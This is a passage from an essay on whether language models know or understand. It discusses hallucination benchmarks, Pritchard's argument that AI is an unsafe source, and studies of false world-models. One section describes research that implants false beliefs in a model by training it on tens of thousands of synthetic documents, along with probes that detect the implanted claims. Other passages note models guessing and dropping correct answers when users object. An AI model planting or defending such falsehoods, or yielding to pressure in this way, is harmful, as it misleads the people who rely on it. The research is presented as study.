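Developers now train their strongest models to write out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before the final answer. Models that do this solve more problems, especially those that take many steps. But Millière and Buckner report studies from 2025 by Subbarao Kambhampati, Kaya Stechly and their colleagues in which the validity of the steps had surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer was right. Some models performed better after training on traces with invalid or nonsensical steps.

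Suppose a coat costs £150 before a 20 per cent discount and a 10 per cent tax. A model's trace might run: 20 per cent of 150 is 35, taking 35 from 150 leaves 120, and adding 10 per cent makes 132. The answer is right, but the discount is £30, and 150 minus 35 is 115. If a schoolchild wrote this, we would suspect that she had copied the answer. Millière and Buckner point out that a model need not use each line to get the next, as someone working out a sum on paper does.

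This does no harm to a shopper who only wants the price, but it may leave someone who wants an explanation without understanding. Suppose a model answers "flutter" to the question about the bridge, then describes gusts arriving in time with the deck's own swing. A student who believes it can name the cause engineers blame, but Kvanvig, Grimm and Pritchard would all deny that she understands why the bridge fell, because her explanation is false and not because of any luck.

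Whether the *model* understands in such a case, supposing that it can, depends on how it answers related questions. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) compares definitions of knowledge from philosophy with one that computer scientists have often used, that a model knows a fact if it correctly completes one sentence about it. Crispin Sartwell's definition, one of the least demanding from philosophy, is that knowledge is just true belief, but a belief has to fit with the believer's other beliefs. A model that gives Berlin as the capital of Germany when asked one way and Hamburg when asked another does not meet even this definition. Neither does a model that names flutter as the cause of the collapse and then says the collapse depended on well-timed gusts.

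Changing a question slightly is a good way to test whether a model understands its answer. Hills's tests for human understanding work like this, and researchers have used the same method on models. A 2023 study found that models failed on variations of the old riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. Such failures suggest that a model was matching a familiar pattern. Today's models are much stronger, but a correct answer to a well-known question is still weak evidence about how they reached it, because both the question and its answer may be in the training corpus.

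### How often models guess

Many wrong answers have causes other than errors in the corpus. If the corpus contains no useful information on a subject, a model can say so or give a plausible guess. Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests encourage guessing, because a blank scores no higher than a wrong answer and a guess is sometimes right.

In *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis deducts points for wrong answers and measures how often a model guesses. The firm defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly, which also include those it answers partially or not at all. In October 2026, the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 per cent for both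 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In November, its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59 per cent for the new GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 per cent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

A rate of 50 per cent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. From the firm's figures one can work out what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of right and wrong answers that are right |
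|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79% |

(The figure of 65 comes from the model's overall score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Rounding makes that row add up to 99.)

Claude Opus 5.5 gets the most questions right, but someone who believes every answer a model gives would do better with Gemini 4 Argon. The questions are hard, and the firm recently removed those that were too easy for models, so errors on everyday questions should be much rarer. Some models also guess less than before. GPT-6 Astra's guessing rate was 51 per cent at its release in September 2026, down from 92 per cent for an earlier model.

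### Reliable but unsafe

Pritchard accepts that models are generally right. He argues that trusting one still can't give a person knowledge, because a source can be reliable, meaning that most of its results are true, without being safe. He says that no one should trust a parachute that opens 99 times out of 100 but has a flaw that makes it nearly fail every time, since it could easily fail to open.

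Pritchard's other main example is a lottery. Someone concludes from the long odds alone that her ticket has lost. She is almost certainly right, but she doesn't know that it has lost, because she would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen slightly differently. If she reads the result in a respected newspaper, she does know, because the paper takes great care to print the right numbers. Pritchard adds that you would be appalled if someone tore up your ticket merely because of the odds.

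Pritchard considers generative AI an unsafe source because it sometimes makes things up, including references to works that don't exist. He thinks a model neither tries to be accurate, as a mistaken expert does, nor states what it believes is false, as a liar does, and he describes it with Johan Fredrikzon's phrase "epistemic indifference". He notes that a model usually takes back a false claim as soon as the user challenges it, whereas a deluded person or a determined liar would defend it. He also mentions programs that describe one picture correctly and get another completely wrong, though people can't tell the two apart.

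The conclusion is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Pritchard allows that people can acquire knowledge with a model's help if they have independent support, for example from checking its output. A mathematician who runs a model's proof through a proof-checking program doesn't rely on the model being right. Pritchard also leaves open that developers might one day make AI safe enough to trust.

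### Whether every answer is fragile

Pritchard's parachute example doesn't cleanly separate safety from reliability. He says skydivers carry a reserve so that a failure could not easily happen, not because the main parachute is unreliable. But the reserve also makes the equipment as a whole more reliable. If each parachute fails once in 100 jumps, independently of the other, both fail once in 10,000.

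The lottery is a better example. Suppose a ticket holder concludes from odds of millions to one that the ticket lost, while someone else reads the result in a newspaper. The ticket holder's reasoning is more reliable, since newspapers surely misprint a number more often than that, yet only the newspaper's reader knows that the ticket lost. The newspaper is connected to the draw in a way the odds are not, because it would have printed other numbers if those had come up.

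By that standard, some of a model's answers are much more like the newspaper than the odds. Asked when the Titanic sank, a model gives 1912 because a great many writers with access to the records wrote 1912. Had the ship sunk in 1913, they would have written that, and the model would give 1913. But if someone asks for an obscure engineer's birthday, which appears nowhere in the corpus, the model's guess has no more connection with the fact than the odds have with the draw, even if it is right. It therefore seems better to ask whether a particular answer is safe than whether generative AI is.

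A source's indifference to truth isn't a good reason to think it unsafe either. Pritchard himself compares a model to a thermometer, which can't believe anything. A thermometer is completely indifferent to truth, yet people learn the temperature from it every day. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that when developers train models on people's rankings, they select internal states that contribute to factual accuracy. If that is right, accuracy is part of what some of those states are for, as it is with a thermometer. A model's quick retractions are also poor evidence of indifference, because models sometimes withdraw correct answers when a user objects. Those withdrawals do support Pritchard's claim that the answers are fragile.

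How easily a model's right answer could have been wrong depends on where its errors fall. Suppose two models each answer correctly 95 times in 100. Model A is always right about 95 topics in 100 and always wrong about the other five. Model B gives the right answer to any question 95 times in 100 and makes something up the rest of the time. They are equally reliable, but any right answer from model B could easily have been false, while model A could not easily have given a false answer to a question about one of its 95 good topics.

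The two models also need different checks. If you ask model B the same question three times and take the majority answer, you will be right at least 99.3 per cent of the time. Asking model A three times doesn't help, because it repeats its mistakes as consistently as its correct answers. The resonance story is the kind of mistake one would expect from model A, though real models probably make both kinds.

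Pritchard can reasonably reply that the student doesn't know which topics model A is good at, so her method is to believe whatever it tells her, not just what it says about bridges. That method could easily lead her to a falsehood on the next question. The verdict on model A depends on how broadly we describe her method, and there is no settled rule for that. If we describe it broadly, as Pritchard would, she doesn't know why the bridge fell even when the answer is right, and her position is much like Nero's among the impostors.

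### The officer and the partygoer

Pritchard's new argument is about knowledge, and he doesn't ask whether someone who trusts a language model can understand something. The rest of this section applies his older view of luck and understanding to language models. The conclusions are inferences from that view, not his own claims.

On that view, Nero understands why his house burned down if a real fire officer told him the cause, but not if a partygoer made up an explanation that happened to be right. Which case a language model resembles seems to depend on where its explanation came from.

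| How the right explanation came about | Parallel | Does the student understand? |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned it from engineers who had worked it out | The real officer | Yes, if she can use it |
| The corpus had nothing useful, and a guess came out right | The partygoer who is right by chance | No |
| The cause came from engineers and some details are lucky guesses | A real officer whose story a partygoer has filled out | In part |

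In the first row, nothing went wrong between the facts and the student. Engineers found out about flutter and wrote it down, and the model passed on what they wrote. The only danger is that the model might have made up an equally confident answer to a different question. The student is like someone who asks a real officer surrounded by impostors. So if Pritchard is right that models are unsafe, the student doesn't know why the bridge fell, but she may still understand why.

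The partygoer's answer was worthless to Nero because it had no connection with the fire. An officer who has inspected the house and reports what she found does have that connection, even if she invented causes on other days. One might still object that such an officer would hardly be a good informant even on a truthful day, and that a model is like her because its good and bad answers come from one source, whereas the impostors in Nero's case were other people. But her record doesn't change the connection between this report and the fire. It also matters little that the model, on Pritchard's view, believes nothing, since he says that the pupils of Lackey's creationist teacher can and should rely on her lessons, which she doesn't believe.

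The case in the last row of the table is probably the most common. An explanation may contain a dozen claims, of which the model has good sources for ten. As with the ecologist whose colleague made up one finding, whether the student understands depends on how much the explanation depends on the guessed part. If the model guessed the wind speed, she can still understand why the bridge fell. If it guessed that the deck's own twisting changed the force of the wind on it, she has no better grounds for the central point than the football fan had for the goalkeeper's slip.

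Those who reject Pritchard's older view will credit the student with less understanding, or none. If understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm thinks, a student who can't know something by trusting a model can't understand it that way. Khalifa would add that she would have accepted resonance just as readily, so her understanding is second-rate at best. Kvanvig, however, would say she understands even in the second row, as long as the explanation is true and she sees how its parts connect.

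She can't tell from the answer which row she is in, because a guess can be as fluent as a well-sourced account. This is a practical difficulty even for someone who fully accepts Pritchard's older view. She may understand why the bridge fell without good reason to be confident that she does.

Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, worries about a different loss, that reliable answers could leave people understanding less. On Hila's account, models reliably pass on information that other people have already justified, but have no reflective grasp of the justification. The better they do this, the less reason their users have to work anything out. This is a prediction from theory, and it would apply equally to a good encyclopedia. But a model will also supply the whole chain of reasoning on request, so a student need never construct one.

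Whether the prediction comes true for her depends on what she does with the answer. Suppose she asks how often the eddies would have pushed the deck, learns that it was about once a second, and then times the twisting in the film of the collapse. She now has evidence against resonance that doesn't depend on the model's word, as Pritchard requires for knowledge. The same check has taught her to tell the right explanation from its best-known rival, as Khalifa requires for good understanding.

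## Language models with a consistent but false picture of the world

The student who timed the bridge's twisting could check a model's claim against a film. Finding out what a model has learned is harder when nearly all its predictions are correct, because a false picture of the world can also produce accurate predictions, as Ptolemy's Earth-centered astronomy did. Computer scientists can look for false pictures by training models on material they have chosen, so that they know what the right picture would be.

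### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the kind used for language on the paths of planets in ten million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets. They recorded positions at intervals of a week or six months, and the network had to predict the next positions from the earlier ones. Its predictions became very accurate, even for systems that were not in its training data. Its typical error one step ahead was about 80 times smaller than the error from assuming that nothing had moved.

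Kepler could also predict where planets would go, but he had no law of force. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had got as far as Newton, whose law gives the force between bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

Nobody can read a law directly from the network's 109 million internal numbers, so the researchers extracted one in stages. First they trained the network a little further to predict the size of the force on a planet, using the correct answers for 9,000 systems. Then they had it predict the forces in 1,000 others. A planet's path reveals almost nothing about its own mass, which the force depends on, so they also supplied two correct forces from each of these systems. Finally they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a short formula that reproduces a list of numbers. The program could add, multiply, and take reciprocals,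 sines, cosines and exponentials, so it could have produced Newton's law.

Vafa and colleagues ran the search on five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so this formula gives only values between 0.54 and 1. It leaves out the distance, as do two of the others, and none of the five includes both masses. When they ran the same search on the predictions of a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law all five times.

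They conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a new law for each set of data. If so, it doesn't have a consistent false picture of gravity either. Astronomers could teach Ptolemy's circles as a theory, but cos(cos(2.19m₁)) is probably the search program's best summary of scattered guesses.

The test is a little unfair because Vafa and colleagues computed the training paths from Kepler's equation and left out the planets' pull on one another. Kepler's geometry therefore predicts these paths completely, and the network could predict them without using a force. But they also gave it a hundred small invented tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. A network that had learned Kepler's geometry should treat nearly identical situations alike, and this one often didn't.

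They also tested three general language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave each model a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, then asked for the other 440 numbers without mentioning that these were forces. Most of the answers were poor. Yet in the example they print, multiplying either of two known forces by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212, and dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at each of the other moments would have given all the missing numbers.

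All three models could surely have stated Newton's law, so they were close to the fourth of Rancourt's five states, in which someone has true beliefs but can't use them. The test was small, though, and models have improved a great deal since.

### Cakes at 450 degrees

The orbit network formed its own picture, but in *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false claims in an already trained language model and tested how far they spread. For each of 24 claims, they prepared a long description of a world in which it was true, with supporting reasons and consequences. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. Slocum and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts),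 on the mixture. For comparison, they also tried putting claims in the model's instructions and editing its parameters directly. Direct editing worked badly throughout.

One false claim was that cakes usually bake at 450 °F (232 °C), when the real figure is about 350 °F (177 °C). To test whether the model would use the claim and not just repeat it, the researchers asked for smart-oven code, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. A second model judged whether each answer fitted the false temperature or the true one. For most of the claims, the models gave answers that fitted the falsehood, whether they had learned it from training documents or been given it in their instructions.

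Slocum and colleagues told both groups of models that someone had trained them on something false and that they should answer from first principles. They also had another model argue against the claim for four rounds. The instructed models often gave up the claim, while those trained on documents mostly kept it and argued back. More time to reason made little difference. One model noted in its reasoning that 350 °F was common advice but still settled on 450 °F.

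Slocum and colleagues then looked at the models' internal activity with probes, truth-detecting programs like those that Levinstein and Herrmann tested. Probes that had learned on ordinary facts mostly sorted the implanted falsehoods as true and the facts they had replaced as false. A stricter set of probes, trained to find any difference between implanted falsehoods and real truths, did find one for most claims. The results depended on how plausible the claim was:

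| Kind of claim | Example | How well it took hold |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Even the stricter probes could not pick it out |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | The stricter probes missed three of five |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The model usually kept it under challenge, but the stricter probes could pick it out |
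| Falsehood about basic science | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | The model used it in some tasks and rejected it in others |

The last kind of claim did not really take hold. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. Such a claim is probably hard to absorb because far more facts depend on it than on the temperature of an oven. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance and the earth's year stayed the same, the length of a planet's year would grow with the square of its distance from the sun. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the sun as we are, so its year would last 27 of ours. But it lasts 12, and the training corpus contains that figure and many others like it.

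Slocum and colleagues thus come close to producing the coherent delusion that philosophers imagined in the man who had taken a drug. The 40,000 documents agree because they all derive from a single description, so their agreement adds no evidence that the description is true. However, Slocum and colleagues planted only isolated claims and say that larger, connected systems of belief remain untested. They also discarded answers that the judging model classified as ambiguous, which may make the implanted beliefs look a little firmer than they were.

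*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a way to get this effect without training a new model for every claim. The method trains one model on many claims, with a few hundred documents for each. Each document starts with the claim in a marked block, so the model learns to go along with whatever the block contains. Such a model holds a claim more firmly than one that is only given an instruction. But it gives the claim up when a user keeps objecting, and models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim are less likely to do so.

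### Models trained on old books

Old texts can supply a whole false picture of the world. Physicists of 1900 mostly thought that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, and newspapers discussed canals on Mars. Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a chosen date. The largest of these models is talkie, whose makers Willison (2026) names as Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. Its announcement, *Introducing talkie*, also mentions Ranke-4B and Machina Mirabilis. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick et al., 2026) presents TypewriterLM, and *GPT-1905* is a smaller model whose training text stops just before Einstein published special relativity.

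| Model | Text from before | Training text | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1905 | 1905 | about 40 billion tokens | 3.3 billion |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 54 billion tokens | 7.2 billion |
| talkie | 1931 | 260 billion tokens | 13 billion |

Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 would be easier, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that this doesn't reliably remove what the model has learned about later events. An experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much such knowledge can matter. A modern model had to say which of two accounts reinterpreted the evidence. For example, Einstein's account of moving bodies did, while Lorentz's, which kept the ether, did not. The model was right 87 per cent of the time when the episodes had their usual names, but 48 per cent when the experimenters replaced the names with arbitrary labels (guessing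 would give 50). Relativity was the only episode on which it still did well, with a perfect score, because the algebra is recognisable whatever the quantities are called. Each condition had only 60 trials, but the drop in accuracy is large.

Keeping modern information out of old text is also difficult. Luo and colleagues restrict the answers in TypewriterLM's later training to the vocabulary of historical documents. The makers of talkie scanned their sources with conventional text-recognition software because newer programs sometimes insert modern facts. Even so, their model sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, according to 张 (2026) in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, from the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*. Some of the old documents are probably misdated.

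These models have attracted attention partly because of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In February 2026 he suggested training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, calls this the Einstein Test. The training data would include special relativity, then six years old, and the long-known slight mismatch between Mercury's orbit and Newton's theory. In 1911 Einstein calculated that the sun should bend passing starlight by 0.83 arcseconds, about half of what general relativity predicts, so a model could follow the best physics of 1911 faithfully and still get the wrong answer.

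No model has passed the test. The most direct attempt is Machina Mirabilis, which the independent researcher Michael Hla trained on text from before 1900. 张 reports that Hla described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and the thought experiment about a lift that helped lead Einstein to general relativity. In one answer the model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. Most of its answers failed, and it could not build on the good one. Someone who knows the right theory and reads many answers may well find one that looks like an insight by chance. A physicist who had meant the remark about pulses could have explained why brighter light of the same colour knocks out more electrons but not faster ones.

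A small model's failure is weak evidence about what larger ones could do. Millière and Buckner point out that a competent model can perform poorly because something unrelated gets in the way. Here the most likely obstacle is scale, since old books provide billions of tokens and modern developers use trillions. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) also proposes testing models in artificial worlds with hidden laws. If they succeeded there and with historical theories but found nothing comparable in the real world, the undiscovered theories might be too complicated or too hard to test. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) breaks a physicist's work into induction, formulation, prediction and review, which makes it easier to see where a model fails. The orbit network, for example, would do well only at prediction.

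### What each position implies

Vafa, Slocum and their colleagues don't discuss whether understanding requires truth, and the philosophers who debate this were thinking of people. Applying the philosophers' views to these models is therefore an inference, and it again assumes that models can understand.

| Model and subject | Are its central claims true? | Do they work in practice? | Do they fit together? |
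|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit network, where planets go | Very nearly | Yes | Yes |
| Orbit network, gravity | No | No | No |
| Cake model, baking | No | No | Yes |
| Model of 1911, the planets | Not strictly | Nearly always | Mostly |

A moderate factivist will deny that the cake model understands baking, because cooking times, safety rules and fuel bills all depend on the temperature. He can still allow that it understands why cakes rise, since its mistake about the temperature is peripheral to that. Roman concrete is a simpler case. The model explains why Roman harbours have lasted so well by appealing to methane, and on almost any view a model with the wrong explanation doesn't understand why. The 1911 model is more awkward for the factivist. If taking Newton's law to be exact prevents it from understanding the planets, then Newton didn't understand them either, and it is more natural to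 say with Riggs that both understood them fairly well.

De Regt and Gijsbers require a theory to be effective. This condition is no more generous to the cake explanation, because a cake baked that way would burn on the outside before it set in the middle. It may be more generous to the concrete explanation, depending on who uses it. An engineer who pumped methane over a sea wall wouldn't get the intended result, but a museum guide could repeat the explanation for years without any trouble. That is a reason to doubt the condition, since whether the guide understands the concrete shouldn't depend on whether she ever has to repair any.

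The orbit network predicts positions well, but de Regt also requires that scientists be able to use a theory's features to build models and see what follows. Nobody can do that with the network's 109 million numbers. Astronomers could use the network to find out where Mars will be, but they would understand no more than they did before.

Those who hold that a false picture gives only intelligibility will say that the cake model has that much, since its beliefs fit together as well as the drugged man's. They can't say even that about the orbit network and gravity. The old-text models lie somewhere in between. They learned from thousands of authors who disagreed, so their answer about Martian canals may depend on whether a question sounds like a newspaper or an astronomer.

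Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, define understanding by answers alone and deliberately say nothing about beliefs. Someone understands a subject if her answers to questions about it score well on average, say 70 per cent, and almost none of them are ridiculous, say fewer than one in a thousand. Suppose 2 per cent of questions about cooking depend on the temperature of a cake, and a model answers all of these absurdly and everything else correctly. Its average is 98 per cent, but its rate of ridiculous answers is 20 times the limit, so by this definition it doesn't understand cooking. Dustin Johnson's choice of tour comes up in perhaps one sports question in 100,000, so a model that is wrong about that can still understand sport.

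The result is surprisingly close to moderate factivism, except that how often a matter comes up replaces how central it is. The reason Roman concrete lasts is central to understanding the material, but on this definition a false belief about that reason would not count against understanding if hardly anyone asked. The definition also still depends on truth, since whoever scores the answers has to know which ones are right.

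### Whether a model can idealize

A physicist who uses the ideal gas model accepts its false assumption without believing it, so a factivist doesn't count it as a mistake. If a language model treats the same assumption as fact, the factivist has to count it as one. De Regt and Gijsbers could treat the physicist and the language model alike as long as their predictions agree, but these will differ for a dense gas.

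The inverse-cube model calculated with the law in one setting and called it false in another. It seems more likely that different questions brought out different parts of its training than that it was idealizing, as a physicist does with the ideal gas. A physicist can use the ideal gas law and call it false in the same conversation, and can explain how the two fit together. Nothing in Slocum and colleagues' account suggests that the model connected its two answers. Assuming inverse-cube gravity also doesn't make any calculation easier or draw attention to anything, so there would be no reason to do it on purpose.

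Slocum and colleagues found one sign that a model may represent an implanted falsehood a little like a supposition. One of the stricter probes relied partly on internal features that respond to hypothetical scenarios. The researchers are cautious, because the invented documents contain more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up on other oddities of that kind. Millière and Buckner also warn that decoding something from a model's activity doesn't show that the model uses it. To show that it does, someone would have to change the activity and see whether the answers change. If switching off the "hypothetical" features made a model defend the 450 °F claim more firmly, that would be fairly good evidence that it had been treating the claim as a supposition.

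Another result from Vafa and colleagues is closer to a useful falsehood. They trained networks on records of the board game Othello, and later trained one of them to draw the board produced by a series of moves. It often put pieces in the wrong places, yet the legal next moves on its faulty board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards as alike when the same moves were legal on both. The remaining errors were mostly harmless to the task, like those in a good idealization. One could say that training partly plays the role of a physicist's judgement, since it removes the errors that spoil predictions and leaves the rest. But the network could not identify which squares it had wrong, and the errors could matter when Vafa and colleagues asked for something else that depended on the whole board, such as who had more pieces.

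Language models have an advantage over the Othello networks because physicists write down their assumptions. A textbook that sets the forces between molecules to zero usually says that real molecules do interact, and a model trained on the textbook can learn both. Models trained only on old text lack such warnings where writers at the time had none to give. Before 1915 hardly anyone presented Newton's law of gravity as an approximation, so a model trained on text up to 1911 would probably treat Mercury's orbit as an odd exception. An implanted claim comes with no warning, since all the invented documents are written as if it were true.

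*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* puts the claim in a marked block at the start, which is rather like writing "suppose that" in front of it. The model gives up the claim when a user objects. This is a failure if the goal is for the model to believe the claim, but it is what one would hope for from someone who had accepted it only for a calculation. Even then, a user's objection is a poor substitute for knowing where the assumption breaks down. A model that treated the ideal gas as an idealization would use the ideal gas law for the nitrogen in a room and drop it for carbon dioxide at ten atmospheres, without waiting for an objection.
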